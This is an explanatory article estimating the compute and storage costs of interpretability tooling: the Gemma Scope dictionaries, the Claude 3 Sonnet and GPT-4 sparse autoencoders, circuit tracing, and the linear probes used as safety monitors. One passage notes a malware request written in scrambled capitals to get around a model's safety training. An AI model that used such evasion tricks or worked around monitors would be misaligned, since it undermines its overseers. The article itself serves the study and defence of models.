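The million-latent dictionaries cover only six of more than 200 sites but account for about 30% of the compute. Each has eight times as many latents as the standard dictionary on the 9B model and was trained on twice as many tokens, so one run takes 16 times as much compute. Training 16,384-latent dictionaries on every site of both models, at five sparsity settings per site, took less than 4% of the total.

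Google DeepMind trained dictionaries at several sparsity settings so that users could choose how many latents are active at once. Training each dictionary in the table at only one setting would have taken about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs, or 17% of the actual total. A laboratory that already knew which setting it wanted could train a dictionary of 131,072 latents on every layer of Gemma 2 9B with 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a little over 1% of the model's training compute.

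Harvesting activations took about 30% of the compute for the 27B model, compared with about 1% for the suite as a whole. Running the model over 8 billion tokens takes 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and only 18 dictionaries shared that harvest.

### Twenty pebibytes of activations

Lieberum and colleagues saved the activations to disk before training. Each number takes four bytes at 32-bit precision, so 8 billion tokens at one site of the residual stream in Gemma 2 9B take up:

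8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is 115 terabytes, or 104 tebibytes (TiB, a binary unit about 10% larger than a terabyte). The paper rounds it to 100 TiB and gives about 17 pebibytes (PiB, 1,024 TiB each) for all the sites in the 2B and 9B models. The full project used about 20 PiB. The difference comes from the dictionaries trained on 16 billion tokens, the 27B model, and a large reserve of extra tokens.

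A dictionary with 131,072 latents on the residual stream takes up 3.8 gigabytes, about 1/30,000 as much space as its training activations. The activations aren't needed after training, so the 20 PiB is temporary storage.

Storing activations at 16-bit precision would halve the space they take up. Lieberum and colleagues found that running finished dictionaries at 16-bit made a negligible difference to their quality, but they trained everything at 32-bit, so they did not test whether 16-bit also works for training.

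Storage speed matters as well as capacity. Each training run on Gemma 2 9B has to read more than 1 GiB per second to keep its chips busy, so six simultaneous runs with different sparsity settings on the same site would need over 6 GiB per second if each read its own copy of the data. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this by putting several servers per site between the disks and the training runs. Each server reads its own slice of the data, holds some batches in memory, and sends them to every run that requests them, so the disks deliver each batch only once for all the runs.

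This works smoothly only if the runs keep pace with each other, but narrow dictionaries train faster than wide ones, and runs also crash and restart. Each run therefore records which batches it has used, and a server can go through its slice again for any run that has fallen behind. As a result, two dictionaries for the same site may not train on the same activations in the same order. Lieberum and colleagues judged the gain in speed well worth this. They took a similar shortcut by shuffling activations only within groups of about a million. They suspect that a perfect shuffle would help little, but they did not check.

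### Is storing cheaper than regenerating?

Gemma Scope justifies using this much disk space by claiming that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. The calculation isn't published, but it is easy to approximate for one site in the middle of Gemma 2 9B.

Regenerating the activations for 8 billion tokens at a layer halfway through the model takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, because the model can stop at that layer. If an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed and rents for $2.50 an hour, the job takes about 50 hours and costs about $120. Storing the 115 terabytes of activations on hard disks would cost $2,300, assuming disks cost $20 per terabyte and last five years. Cloud storage at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $2,300 every month.

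| | 10 days | 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Owned disks | $13 | $130 |
| Rented cloud storage | $770 | $7,700 |
| Regenerating once | $120 | $120 |

At these prices, the claim roughly holds for 10 days of storage on owned disks but fails at 100 days, when storing costs as much as regenerating. Servers, electricity and spare copies would raise the cost of storage. On the other hand, harvesting code often runs far below 40% of peak speed. At 10%, regenerating would cost $480, and even 100 days on owned disks would cost just over a quarter of that. A company with its own data centres could plausibly get the result that Lieberum and colleagues report, and they say that the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure.

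The claim is wrong for anyone renting storage. Storing the activations in the cloud for ten days costs six times as much as regenerating them, and storing them for 100 days costs over 60 times as much.

The comparison also changes with the number of sites. A single full pass through Gemma 2 9B produces the activations for all 126 sites and costs about $260 on the same assumptions, while keeping all of them on owned disks for 10 days costs over $1,600. However, using that single pass without storing anything would mean training every dictionary at the same time. With 11 dictionaries per site and eight chips per dictionary, that would take about 11,000 chips.

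Reuse makes storing activations worthwhile. If the 11 dictionaries at one site train at different times and each needs a fresh harvest, the six wide ones need 8 billion tokens each and the five narrow ones need 4 billion each. The total equals eight and a half harvests of 8 billion tokens and costs about $1,000, while owned disks cost $130 for 100 days. Rented storage still costs more than repeating the harvests, unless the researcher finishes within about two weeks.

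Lieberum and colleagues would generate activations during training, rather than store them, if they had too little disk space, if their disks were too slow, or if they knew all the settings in advance. In the last case, every dictionary for a site could learn from the same pass. They valued being able to change the sparsity separately from everything else and to retrain whenever they liked. That freedom is probably a better argument for storing activations than the savings, which depend heavily on who owns the disks.

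### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a larger suite for Gemma 3, the next generation of its open models. It covers every layer of models in five sizes (270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters), with dictionaries for both the base and chat models at each size. The 2024 suite covered only three layers of its largest model, Gemma 2 27B.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for every layer at the same three sites as before, with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents and two sparsity settings for each width. Every layer also has transcoders in the same widths and sparsities, with and without a skip connection. The skip connection is an extra linear map from input to output that handles the simple part of the MLP's work, so that the latents can represent the rest. Four layers in each model have more widths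 and settings, with up to a million latents on the residual stream.

The five models have 188 layers in total. The suite has 12 dictionaries and 8 transcoders per layer for both the base and chat versions of each model, which makes about 7,500 altogether, not counting the extra ones at the four selected layers. The 2024 suite had a little over 2,000.

According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters. The storage is about five times the 2024 figure of 20 PiB (22.5 petabytes). At $20 per terabyte, the disks alone would cost $2.2 million, and renting the same space would cost that much every month.

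It is unclear whether the reported parameter totals count every version of each dictionary. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 numbers, so a full set of its residual-stream and MLP dictionaries at the larger width has about 350 billion weights. Two sparsity settings for each of the base and chat models bring the total to 1.4 trillion, before counting anything else in the suite. "Over 1 trillion" is therefore either a very loose lower bound or a count that leaves out the repeated versions. The 2024 paper's "hundreds of billions" is similarly ambiguous, since its dictionaries have about 220 billion weights if each counts once and 1.3 trillion if every sparsity setting counts.

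Google DeepMind has not published the compute for Gemma Scope 2 as a share of pretraining compute. Only the pretraining compute is easy to estimate. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 27B model trained on 14 trillion tokens. By the 6N rule, that takes about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, five times as much as Gemma 2 9B.

McDougall and colleagues largely kept the first suite's training methods, so 8 billion tokens per dictionary is a reasonable guess. With that many tokens, training the wider dictionaries and transcoders at every layer of the 27B base model would take about 8 × 10²² FLOPs by the usual formula. This is more than the entire first suite took, but only 3% to 4% of the compute used to train the 27B model. The share is much lower than 15% mainly because Google trained the model for so long. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and it leaves out the four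 selected layers and everything for the chat model.

One extra step in the second suite takes much more compute per token. McDougall and colleagues briefly trained a few finished dictionaries further, this time to keep the language model's predictions the same when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Stored activations aren't enough for this, because the gradient has to pass back through the language model. For a dictionary with 262,000 latents at the middle of the 27B model, the language model's part of the work takes about six times as much compute as the autoencoder's. That is manageable for a short run on a few dictionaries, but thousands would require a great deal of compute.

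### Starting from dictionaries that already exist

Training separate dictionaries for chat models would double the number of long training runs, so the first suite included only a few. Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, then replaced its activations with dictionary reconstructions. Dictionaries trained on the base model damaged its predictions only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model. Google's page for the 2024 release's chat dictionaries, *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, cites this result as the reason there are not more.

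The transfer isn't perfect, since the base dictionaries did noticeably worse on a direct measure of reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If they are right, a base dictionary would miss the new features, which are specific to how the model behaves as an assistant and are likely to be what a safety researcher is looking for.

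Gemma Scope 2 warm-starts each chat dictionary, beginning training from the weights of the finished base dictionary instead of random numbers. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, had each Gemma model write its own responses, and continued training on the activations. They report that this converges faster than starting from scratch and keeps the sparsity stable.

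The number of tokens used for the continued training isn't reported. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains about a million conversations, so at a few hundred tokens per response it would supply a few hundred million tokens. Training on each about once would take around a twentieth of the compute of a full run on 8 billion tokens. Generating responses is slower than processing existing text because the model produces one token at a time, but every site can share the same responses.

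Another advantage of a warm start is that the latents stay in the same positions. Latent 500 in the chat dictionary started out as latent 500 in the base dictionary, so a researcher can see how it changed. With two dictionaries trained from scratch, the researcher would first have to match up the latents, and many would have no good match. The risk is that some latents may keep representing the base model's concepts when training from scratch would have used them for something new. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier work at DeepMind that found that moving to a chat model usually doesn't require replacing many latents.

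A crosscoder is an autoencoder that reconstructs the activations at several layers from one shared set of latents, so a concept that persists through the model can have one latent instead of one per layer. Each crosscoder in Gemma Scope 2 covers four layers. Each latent reads from one of those layers and can help reconstruct that layer and any later one. A cross-layer transcoder does the equivalent for the MLPs of every layer at once. Its cost rises steeply with the number of layers, and Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models.

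The obvious way to start a crosscoder is to join together latents from the four single-layer dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues tried this and got many duplicates, since the same concept often had a latent at each layer. Their solution goes through the dictionaries from the earliest layer to the latest:

1. Take a group of latents from the start of the current layer's dictionary. The training method, called Matryoshka, makes the first latents in a dictionary give a usable reconstruction by themselves, so these are the most useful ones to keep.
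2. For each latent taken, find the most similar latent in each later dictionary, by comparing the direction that the earlier latent writes with the direction that the later one reads.
3. Cross those similar latents off, so that the later layers contribute something else.

The combined dictionary starts with too many latents active at once because it combines the active latents of four dictionaries. Cutting the number immediately could disrupt training, so McDougall and colleagues lower the target gradually over 50,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens at 4,096 tokens per step.

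The warm start saves compute because most of the learning happens in single-layer dictionaries, which train faster and are easier to spread across many chips. Google DeepMind needed those dictionaries anyway, so using them as a starting point required no extra training. As evidence that the method works, McDougall and colleagues compare the crosscoder's directions before and after training. The similarity falls but stays fairly high, which they take as a sign that the single-layer latents were already close to suitable for the crosscoder. The similarity could also stay high because training rarely moves the directions far from any starting point. Training a crosscoder from random weights to the same quality would help separate the two explanations and show how much compute the warm start saved.

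## Dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4: one layer of a very large model

Gemma Scope covers every layer of fairly small models. A few weeks before its release in 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had each trained very wide dictionaries at a single layer of a large commercial model. Anthropic's widest dictionary has 34 million latents and OpenAI's has 16 million, while the standard dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B have at most 131,072. Both companies think they are still far from finding every concept, even at that one layer.

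### Claude 3 Sonnet at its middle layer

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. The dictionaries have 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents.

Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it made the dictionary cheaper to train. Its activations are shorter than the vectors inside an MLP, so each latent needs fewer weights. The other reason is that a model may build up one concept over several layers, a problem Anthropic calls cross-layer superposition. A dictionary on the residual stream may catch everything the earlier layers contributed to the concept, though not what later layers add. The team picked the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

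On a fixed compute budget, a wider dictionary gets fewer training steps. To find the best split, Templeton and colleagues varied the number of latents and the number of steps, and recorded which combination reached the lowest training loss at each budget. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so 100 times the compute would call for a bit more than ten times the latents and a bit less than ten times the steps. They used this analysis to choose the length of the 34-million-latent run.

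This rule gives each latent fewer training tokens as the dictionary grows. That is sensible for achieving a low average loss, since a latent for something that appears once in 10 million tokens hardly affects the average, but less sensible for finding rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues call the loss a useful proxy for interpretability but have little confidence that it is the best one.

Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate what these dictionaries cost to train, because Anthropic published only one of the three numbers in the cost formula, the number of latents. It withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet for safety and competitive reasons, and left the units off some of the plots. Without the model's size, outsiders also can't estimate its pretraining compute or the dictionaries' share of it.

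### Dead latents

Much of the compute for Anthropic's widest dictionary went to latents that ended up dead. Gao and colleagues used the same 10-million-token test for dead latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, which the table includes.

| Model | Latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
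| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Increasing Anthropic's dictionary size from 4 million to 34 million latents multiplied the compute per token by eight but the number of live latents by only about four. OpenAI's dictionary has half as many latents as Anthropic's largest, but more live ones.

Dead latents rarely recover without help because they get no gradient. Gao and colleagues found two changes that keep most latents alive. They start each latent with its encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that it responds to the same pattern it writes. They also add the second loss term mentioned earlier, which trains a few hundred dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. This gives the dead latents a gradient and pulls them towards patterns missing from the dictionary. Without either change, up to 90% of latents died in their tests.

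The 65% figure may slightly overstate the waste. A latent that responds to one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of never activating in a 10-million-token sample, assuming that tokens are independent. Some latents counted as dead could therefore be working but respond only to very rare concepts. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because the extra latents are meant to find concepts that rare.

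### Sixteen million latents for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens, five times as many as Gemma Scope's standard run. It takes its input from GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the model, where they expected to find many concepts without the layer being too specialised for predicting the next token. They fed GPT-4 passages of only 64 tokens, and acknowledge that these may be too short to show its most interesting behaviour.

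OpenAI hasn't published the length of GPT-4's activations or its pretraining compute, so estimating the dictionary's cost takes two assumptions. The first is that GPT-4's activations have 12,288 numbers, as GPT-3's do. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside commentary, makes a similar assumption for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 30,000 as an upper bound. The second is that pretraining GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is a common outside guess. Taking 16 million to mean 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, the usual formula gives:

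12 × 16,777,216 × 12,288 × 40 × 10⁹ ≈ 9.9 × 10²² FLOPs

Without sparse kernels, training the autoencoder would take 0.5% of GPT-4's assumed pretraining compute. OpenAI used sparse kernels, which at best cut the arithmetic by a factor of six, to 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs, or 0.08%. The real figure is between these two, and it scales in proportion to the assumed number of values in each activation. With 30,000 values, the range would be 0.2% to 1.2%.

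Harvesting the activations also takes compute. A forward pass uses a third as much per token as pretraining, so the harvest's share of pretraining compute depends only on the number of tokens. If GPT-4 trained on 10 trillion tokens, which is another guess, running 40 billion tokens through five sixths of the model takes about 0.1% of its pretraining compute. With efficient kernels, the harvest could have taken as much compute as training the autoencoder.

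Under the same assumption about activation length, the dictionary has 412 billion weights, more than twice as many as GPT-3. At 32-bit precision they fill 1.6 terabytes, and the optimizer stores two more numbers for every weight. No single chip could hold this, so Gao and colleagues split the dictionary into 512 parts on different chips (512-way sharding). An even split puts 32,768 latents on each chip.

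Splitting a TopK dictionary across chips requires extra communication, because the strongest latents have to be chosen from all the chips together. The chips exchange their strongest candidates for every token, and Gao and colleagues cap the number each chip can send to reduce traffic. Large batches also help, because they spread the communication overhead over more tokens. Some standard ways of dividing up a language model don't work here because an autoencoder has only two layers. At the largest sizes, a naive implementation could be ten times slower than Gao and colleagues' version.

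They still ran out of compute before the dictionary converged. At the H100 price and utilization used for Gemma 2 9B in the last section, the training arithmetic would cost between about $30,000 and $170,000. That doesn't sound like much for OpenAI, and it is tiny next to the cost of GPT-4's pretraining. But the team also needed compute for many smaller runs to choose learning rates and fit trends, and a research team gets only part of a company's chips.

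When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. On the more common 0-to-1 scale described earlier, the dictionary scores 0.982. That scale uses zeroing the residual stream as its baseline, which damages a model so badly that even a poor dictionary scores well, so Gao and colleagues prefer to express the loss in compute. More training would probably have improved the 10% figure, but replacing activations at several layers would add up the errors from each, and this test replaced them at only one.

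### Comparing the GPT-4 dictionary with Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope took about 15% of the compute used to pretrain Gemma 2 9B. Under the assumptions above, the GPT-4 dictionary took at most half a percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. That share is lower only because it covers one dictionary instead of the more than 2,000 in Gemma Scope.

Training one standard dictionary for Gemma 2 9B took 0.01% as much compute as pretraining the model. By the same formula, the GPT-4 dictionary's share of its model's pretraining compute is about 50 times as large. The GPT-4 dictionary has 128 times as many latents, its input activations have 3.4 times as many dimensions, and it was trained on five times as many tokens, so it took about 2,200 times as much compute to train. Pretraining GPT-4 took only 45 times as much compute as pretraining Gemma 2 9B, based on the assumed figure for GPT-4.

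If GPT-4 has 96 layers, like GPT-3, training a 16-million-latent dictionary on the residual stream at every layer would take 8% of GPT-4's pretraining compute with perfect sparse kernels, or nearly half without them. Copying Gemma Scope's approach, with three sites per layer and six sparsity settings per site, would mean training 1,728 dictionaries, which would take about 1.4 times GPT-4's pretraining compute with perfect kernels and 8.6 times without.

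### How slowly the error falls

More compute makes a dictionary better, but only slowly. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and fitted a curve to the lowest error they could reach with each amount of compute:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the dictionary's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The error is normalised so that a dictionary that always outputs the average activation scores 1 and perfect reconstruction scores 0.

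| C | Predicted error |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.41 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.31 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 |
| 10⁻² | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.15 |

The runs behind the fit used roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The last two rows are therefore extrapolations by factors of a thousand and a hundred thousand, which is too far to be reliable. Even if the trend held, raising the compute from a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute to all of it would only cut the error from 0.24 to 0.15. Halving the part of the error above 0.09 would take about 3,800 times as much compute.

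According to the fit, the 0.09 is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected any to remain, since a large enough autoencoder can in principle reproduce its input exactly. They suggest that activations contain some unstructured noise, or other kinds of structure that the method handles badly.

A second law in the same paper gives a reason to distrust the extrapolated rows. For dictionaries trained until they stop improving, it predicts the error from the number of latents and the number active at once. This law also has an error floor, which is 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.16 with 512, the fewest and most tested. The first law predicts an error of 0.15 at C = 1, which is below both floors. At least one of the two laws must therefore fail before that point, unless the dictionary uses more than 512 active latents.

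Error is also an imperfect measure of what more compute achieves. As Gao and colleagues point out, a dictionary with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible activation and rebuild each token perfectly from a single latent, without explaining anything. They consider it arguably unprincipled to compare errors across widths, because a wider dictionary has an easier task. The curve is best read as showing diminishing returns in reconstruction, not in finding more concepts, which has its own relationship to cost.

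### Rare concepts and the cost of a complete dictionary

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in their dictionary of 34 million latents, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To find out which concepts are missing, "Scaling Monosemanticity" tested chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 examples of each. It gave Sonnet a prompt containing each concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and looked at the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description was specific to that concept.

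The best predictor of whether a concept had its own latent was how often its name appears in text like the dictionary's training data. Elements that people mention often nearly always had a latent, and obscure ones didn't. The cutoff frequency was similar for all four categories and lower for larger dictionaries. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of *live* latents. For the widest dictionary, that is slightly less than one token in 12 million.

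By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents before it is likely to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues point out that if each latent needs a fixed number of examples of its concept during training, the number of tokens also has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Doubling the latents therefore doubles both the compute per token and the number of tokens, which quadruples the total compute.

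Scaling up the GPT-4 dictionary gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to train one with a billion latents. That is 60 times its width. With 60 times as many tokens, or 2.4 trillion, training would take about 3,600 times as much compute. If the original took 0.08% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, which is the low figure, the larger dictionary would take about three times GPT-4's entire pretraining compute, for one site at one layer. If tokens could grow more slowly than width, as OpenAI found for smaller dictionaries, it would still take about 70% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

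Templeton and colleagues think they probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains, even at the middle layer. They say that finding all of them, at every layer, would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They call this untenable and say the field needs far more efficient algorithms, either to reduce the compute that wide autoencoders need or to learn rare features from less data. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that fully mapping a frontier model may take "billions or trillions of features". Under the quadratic rule, a trillion latents would take well over a million times GPT-4's pretraining compute and 2.4 quadrillion tokens of text, about 170 times what Google used to train Gemma 3 27B.

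Neither company knows how many features there are. In the discussion below *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one reader guesses 67 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, assuming a model can store roughly as many features as the square of its activation length. Another estimate there, based on how much a model of 70 billion parameters can memorise, is 500 million. Both are guesses about a model whose size isn't public, but they show how much the answer depends on what counts as a feature.

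A dictionary may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by activating one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. The reconstruction would then contain the information, but a researcher searching for a New York City latent wouldn't find one. This is a problem for safety work, where the researcher may be looking for one particular concept.

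A wider dictionary splits some existing concepts into several latents and also adds new concepts. The single latent for San Francisco in Anthropic's 1-million-latent dictionary becomes two in the next size and eleven in the largest, while a group of earthquake latents has no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. A wider dictionary also doesn't reliably keep what a narrower one found. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* takes 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic listed for the smallest dictionary and finds matches for only seven in the list for the largest. A reader objects that the lists may be incomplete, and searching the whole dictionary could turn up more matches. The evidence is weak, but it fits the low recurrence between training runs described earlier.

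Adding text about a rare concept to a dictionary's training data may be a cheaper way to find that concept. This should work if the latent is missing because the concept was rare in the dictionary's training text. If the concept was rare in the model's own training data, the model may represent it too faintly for extra text to make much difference. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right, because Anthropic trained its dictionaries on text similar to Sonnet's pretraining data. The first explanation would favour small dictionaries trained on chosen subjects, but these give up part of the point of a dictionary, since someone has to decide beforehand what to look for.

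### What circuit tracing costs

Listing the concepts at one layer doesn't explain how the model computes them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to follow a computation from the prompt to the answer using cross-layer transcoders. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder helps predict the MLP output at its own layer and at every later one.

Each latent therefore has a separate output direction for every layer it writes to. In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, that averages 13.5 output directions per latent, compared with one in an ordinary dictionary. Anthropic's researchers haven't published the compute for their own models, but they have estimated it for the Gemma 2 series. The last row compares their estimates with pretraining compute, calculated using the 6N rule.

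| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, all layers together | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| H100-hours at 50% utilization | 210 | 3,844 |
| Share of pretraining compute | 1.2% | 1.6% |

Counting six FLOPs per weight per token reproduces both compute figures to within about 5%. At $2.50 an hour, the larger run would cost about $9,600. It takes about as much compute as training one 131,072-latent dictionary at each of the 126 sites in Gemma 2 9B. It has a similar number of latents per layer, but uses fewer tokens and covers only the MLPs.

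Cross-layer transcoders may still be worth the cost. Ameisen and colleagues compared them with separate transcoders for each layer at the same training cost, and the cross-layer transcoders did better on some measures and about equally well on others. They need fewer latents in total, which makes up for the higher cost of each one. Anthropic also hadn't used sparse kernels, which save the most in the decoder. Most of a cross-layer transcoder's weights are there, so these kernels could cut its training cost by much more than the sixfold limit for an ordinary dictionary.

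Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The largest run used about 16 billion tokens. Haiku's size isn't public, but on a model the shape of Gemma 2 9B, a run like that would take 2.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. This is 32 times the compute in the table and half of what Google used to pretrain Gemma 2 9B.

These transcoders are incomplete in the same way as the one-layer dictionaries. When Anthropic's largest one for an 18-layer research model replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. This was a fairly hard test because the prompts left out the easiest tokens. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku refused a request for malware, written in scrambled capitals, nearly everything on the scrambled words was unexplained error. They attribute such gaps partly to dictionaries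 too small to cover every concept, and note that this prompt was unlike ordinary text, as attempts to get around a model's safety training often are.

Here too, a wider dictionary split a concept across more latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. In the smallest transcoder, with 300,000 latents, one latent was active on six of the prompts. In the 30-million-latent version, almost half of the "during" latents were active on only one prompt. A researcher who pays for the larger version gets finer detail but may then have to group related latents to see what the model is doing.

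Developers have continued to use these methods. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have worked together to replicate and extend the circuit-tracing work. Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders in its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A newly pretrained model has its own directions, so a developer has to pay most of the training cost again to get dictionaries for each new generation.

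## The compute needed to train a probe

Training a linear probe on a model the size of Gemma 2 9B takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or a few minutes on one H100. Running the language model over the labelled examples accounts for nearly all of that compute. Training a single sparse autoencoder on the same model takes about 3,000 times as much, mostly because it needs far more text. Long inputs are the main reason a probe would need much more compute. Kramár and colleagues found that training a probe on prompts of up to a million tokens took 22 times as much compute as training one on short prompts.

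### Harvesting, storing and fitting

The language model runs once over the labelled examples to produce the activations. The researcher saves these, then fits the probe by making many passes over them. In the table below, N is the number of parameters in the language model, T is the total number of tokens in the examples, d is the length of an activation and E is the number of passes. The last column applies the formulas to Gemma 2 9B with 1,000 passes over 3,175 examples, the number in the Gemini training set. It assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per example, or 3.2 million tokens in total.

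| Step | Formula | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting | 2NT FLOPs | 5.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs |
| Storing one layer at 32-bit precision | 4dT bytes | 46 gigabytes |
| Fitting a linear probe | 6dTE FLOPs | 6.8 × 10¹³ FLOPs |

A linear probe has about d weights, so by the 6N rule, fitting it takes about 6d FLOPs per token on each pass. This slightly overcounts, because the activations stay fixed and the probe can skip the gradient for its input, which leaves 4d. With either figure, 1,000 passes of fitting take about a thousandth as much compute as the harvest. The ratio of fitting to harvesting compute is 3dE/N, where E is the number of passes and N is the language model's parameter count, so fitting would take as much compute as the harvest only after about 860,000 passes.

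Some linear probes need even less compute. If a probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, researchers can average the activations first and keep only one vector per example. The result is the same because the average of w·x equals w times the average x. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes this way at Anthropic on about 70,000 prompts in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (June 2025). In the Gemma example, averaging first cuts storage to 46 megabytes and fitting to 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, but the harvest takes as much compute as before.

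At 40% of an H100's peak speed, the harvest would take about two and a half minutes and cost about ten cents at $2.50 an hour. Stopping the model at its middle layer would halve both. Real projects take longer. *KA2L* (2026), a method for choosing which examples to label, takes 5 hours, including inference, to train a classifier at every layer on 10,000 samples using an A100 (an older Nvidia chip).

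To train a probe that judges a model's answers, researchers must first have the model generate answers. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) had each of six models respond to 1,000 prompts from each of two safety datasets, then trained and tested probes on the activations from the responses. Collecting activations this way takes longer than the FLOP count suggests, because generating text uses a chip less efficiently than processing existing text.

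Google DeepMind and Anthropic disagree about whether to save the activations. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend storing them on disk, because this makes it much faster to try out new probe designs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) recommends recomputing them during training, because moving them out of the chips' memory took far longer than regenerating them. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that their probes read one layer, while Anthropic's read every layer at once. In the Gemma example, reading all 42 layers would raise storage from 46 gigabytes to 1.9 terabytes. Fitting would take 42 times as much compute, but still only 5% of the compute used by the harvest.

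### Why a dictionary takes thousands of times more

One standard Gemma Scope dictionary takes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, counting harvesting and training, which is about 3,300 times as much as the probe. The whole suite took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs, about 1.1 million times as much as the probe.

The first ratio comes mostly from the difference in token counts. The dictionary is trained on 8 billion tokens and the probe on 3.2 million, a factor of 2,520, and both need the same forward pass for each token. The remaining factor of 1.3 comes from training the dictionary itself, which adds about 30% to the compute for its forward passes, while fitting the probe adds almost nothing. Training a dictionary of the same width on only 5 million tokens would take about twice as much compute as the probe.

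For a laboratory that already has the activations, training the dictionary takes about 660,000 times as much compute as fitting the linear probe. This is the better figure for a team adding another dictionary or probe to an existing store.

A new language model needs new probes as well as new dictionaries, but Bakker and Louizos found a way to reuse some probes. They describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed reference examples, so a probe trained on one model can be used on another once the new model has processed those examples. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance, but results varied by task. On one set of trivia questions, the score fell from 89 to 73, where 50 is chance. The method saves little compute, because collecting the original activations already took little. Its main benefit is removing the need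 to label examples for the new model.

### How Google DeepMind trained the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used full-batch training for 1,000 steps, each of which was a pass through all the examples. They needed the full production hardware only to collect the activations. They could then train the probes on a small set of TPUs attached to a single machine and test them on ordinary processors.

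Their better probes are larger than a linear probe. Each activation goes through a small network with two layers of 100 units, and attention heads then combine the results across tokens. With ten heads and activations of 3,584 numbers, such a probe has about 370,000 weights. By the 6N rule, fitting it to the 3.2 million tokens in the Gemma example takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or 12% of the compute used to harvest the activations.

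They then repeated the fitting 100 times for each design, starting from different random weights, and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set. For the larger probe, 100 runs would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, 12 times as much as the harvest. Fitting therefore takes more compute than any other step for a team that follows this recipe, although the total is only 1/250 of the compute for one dictionary.

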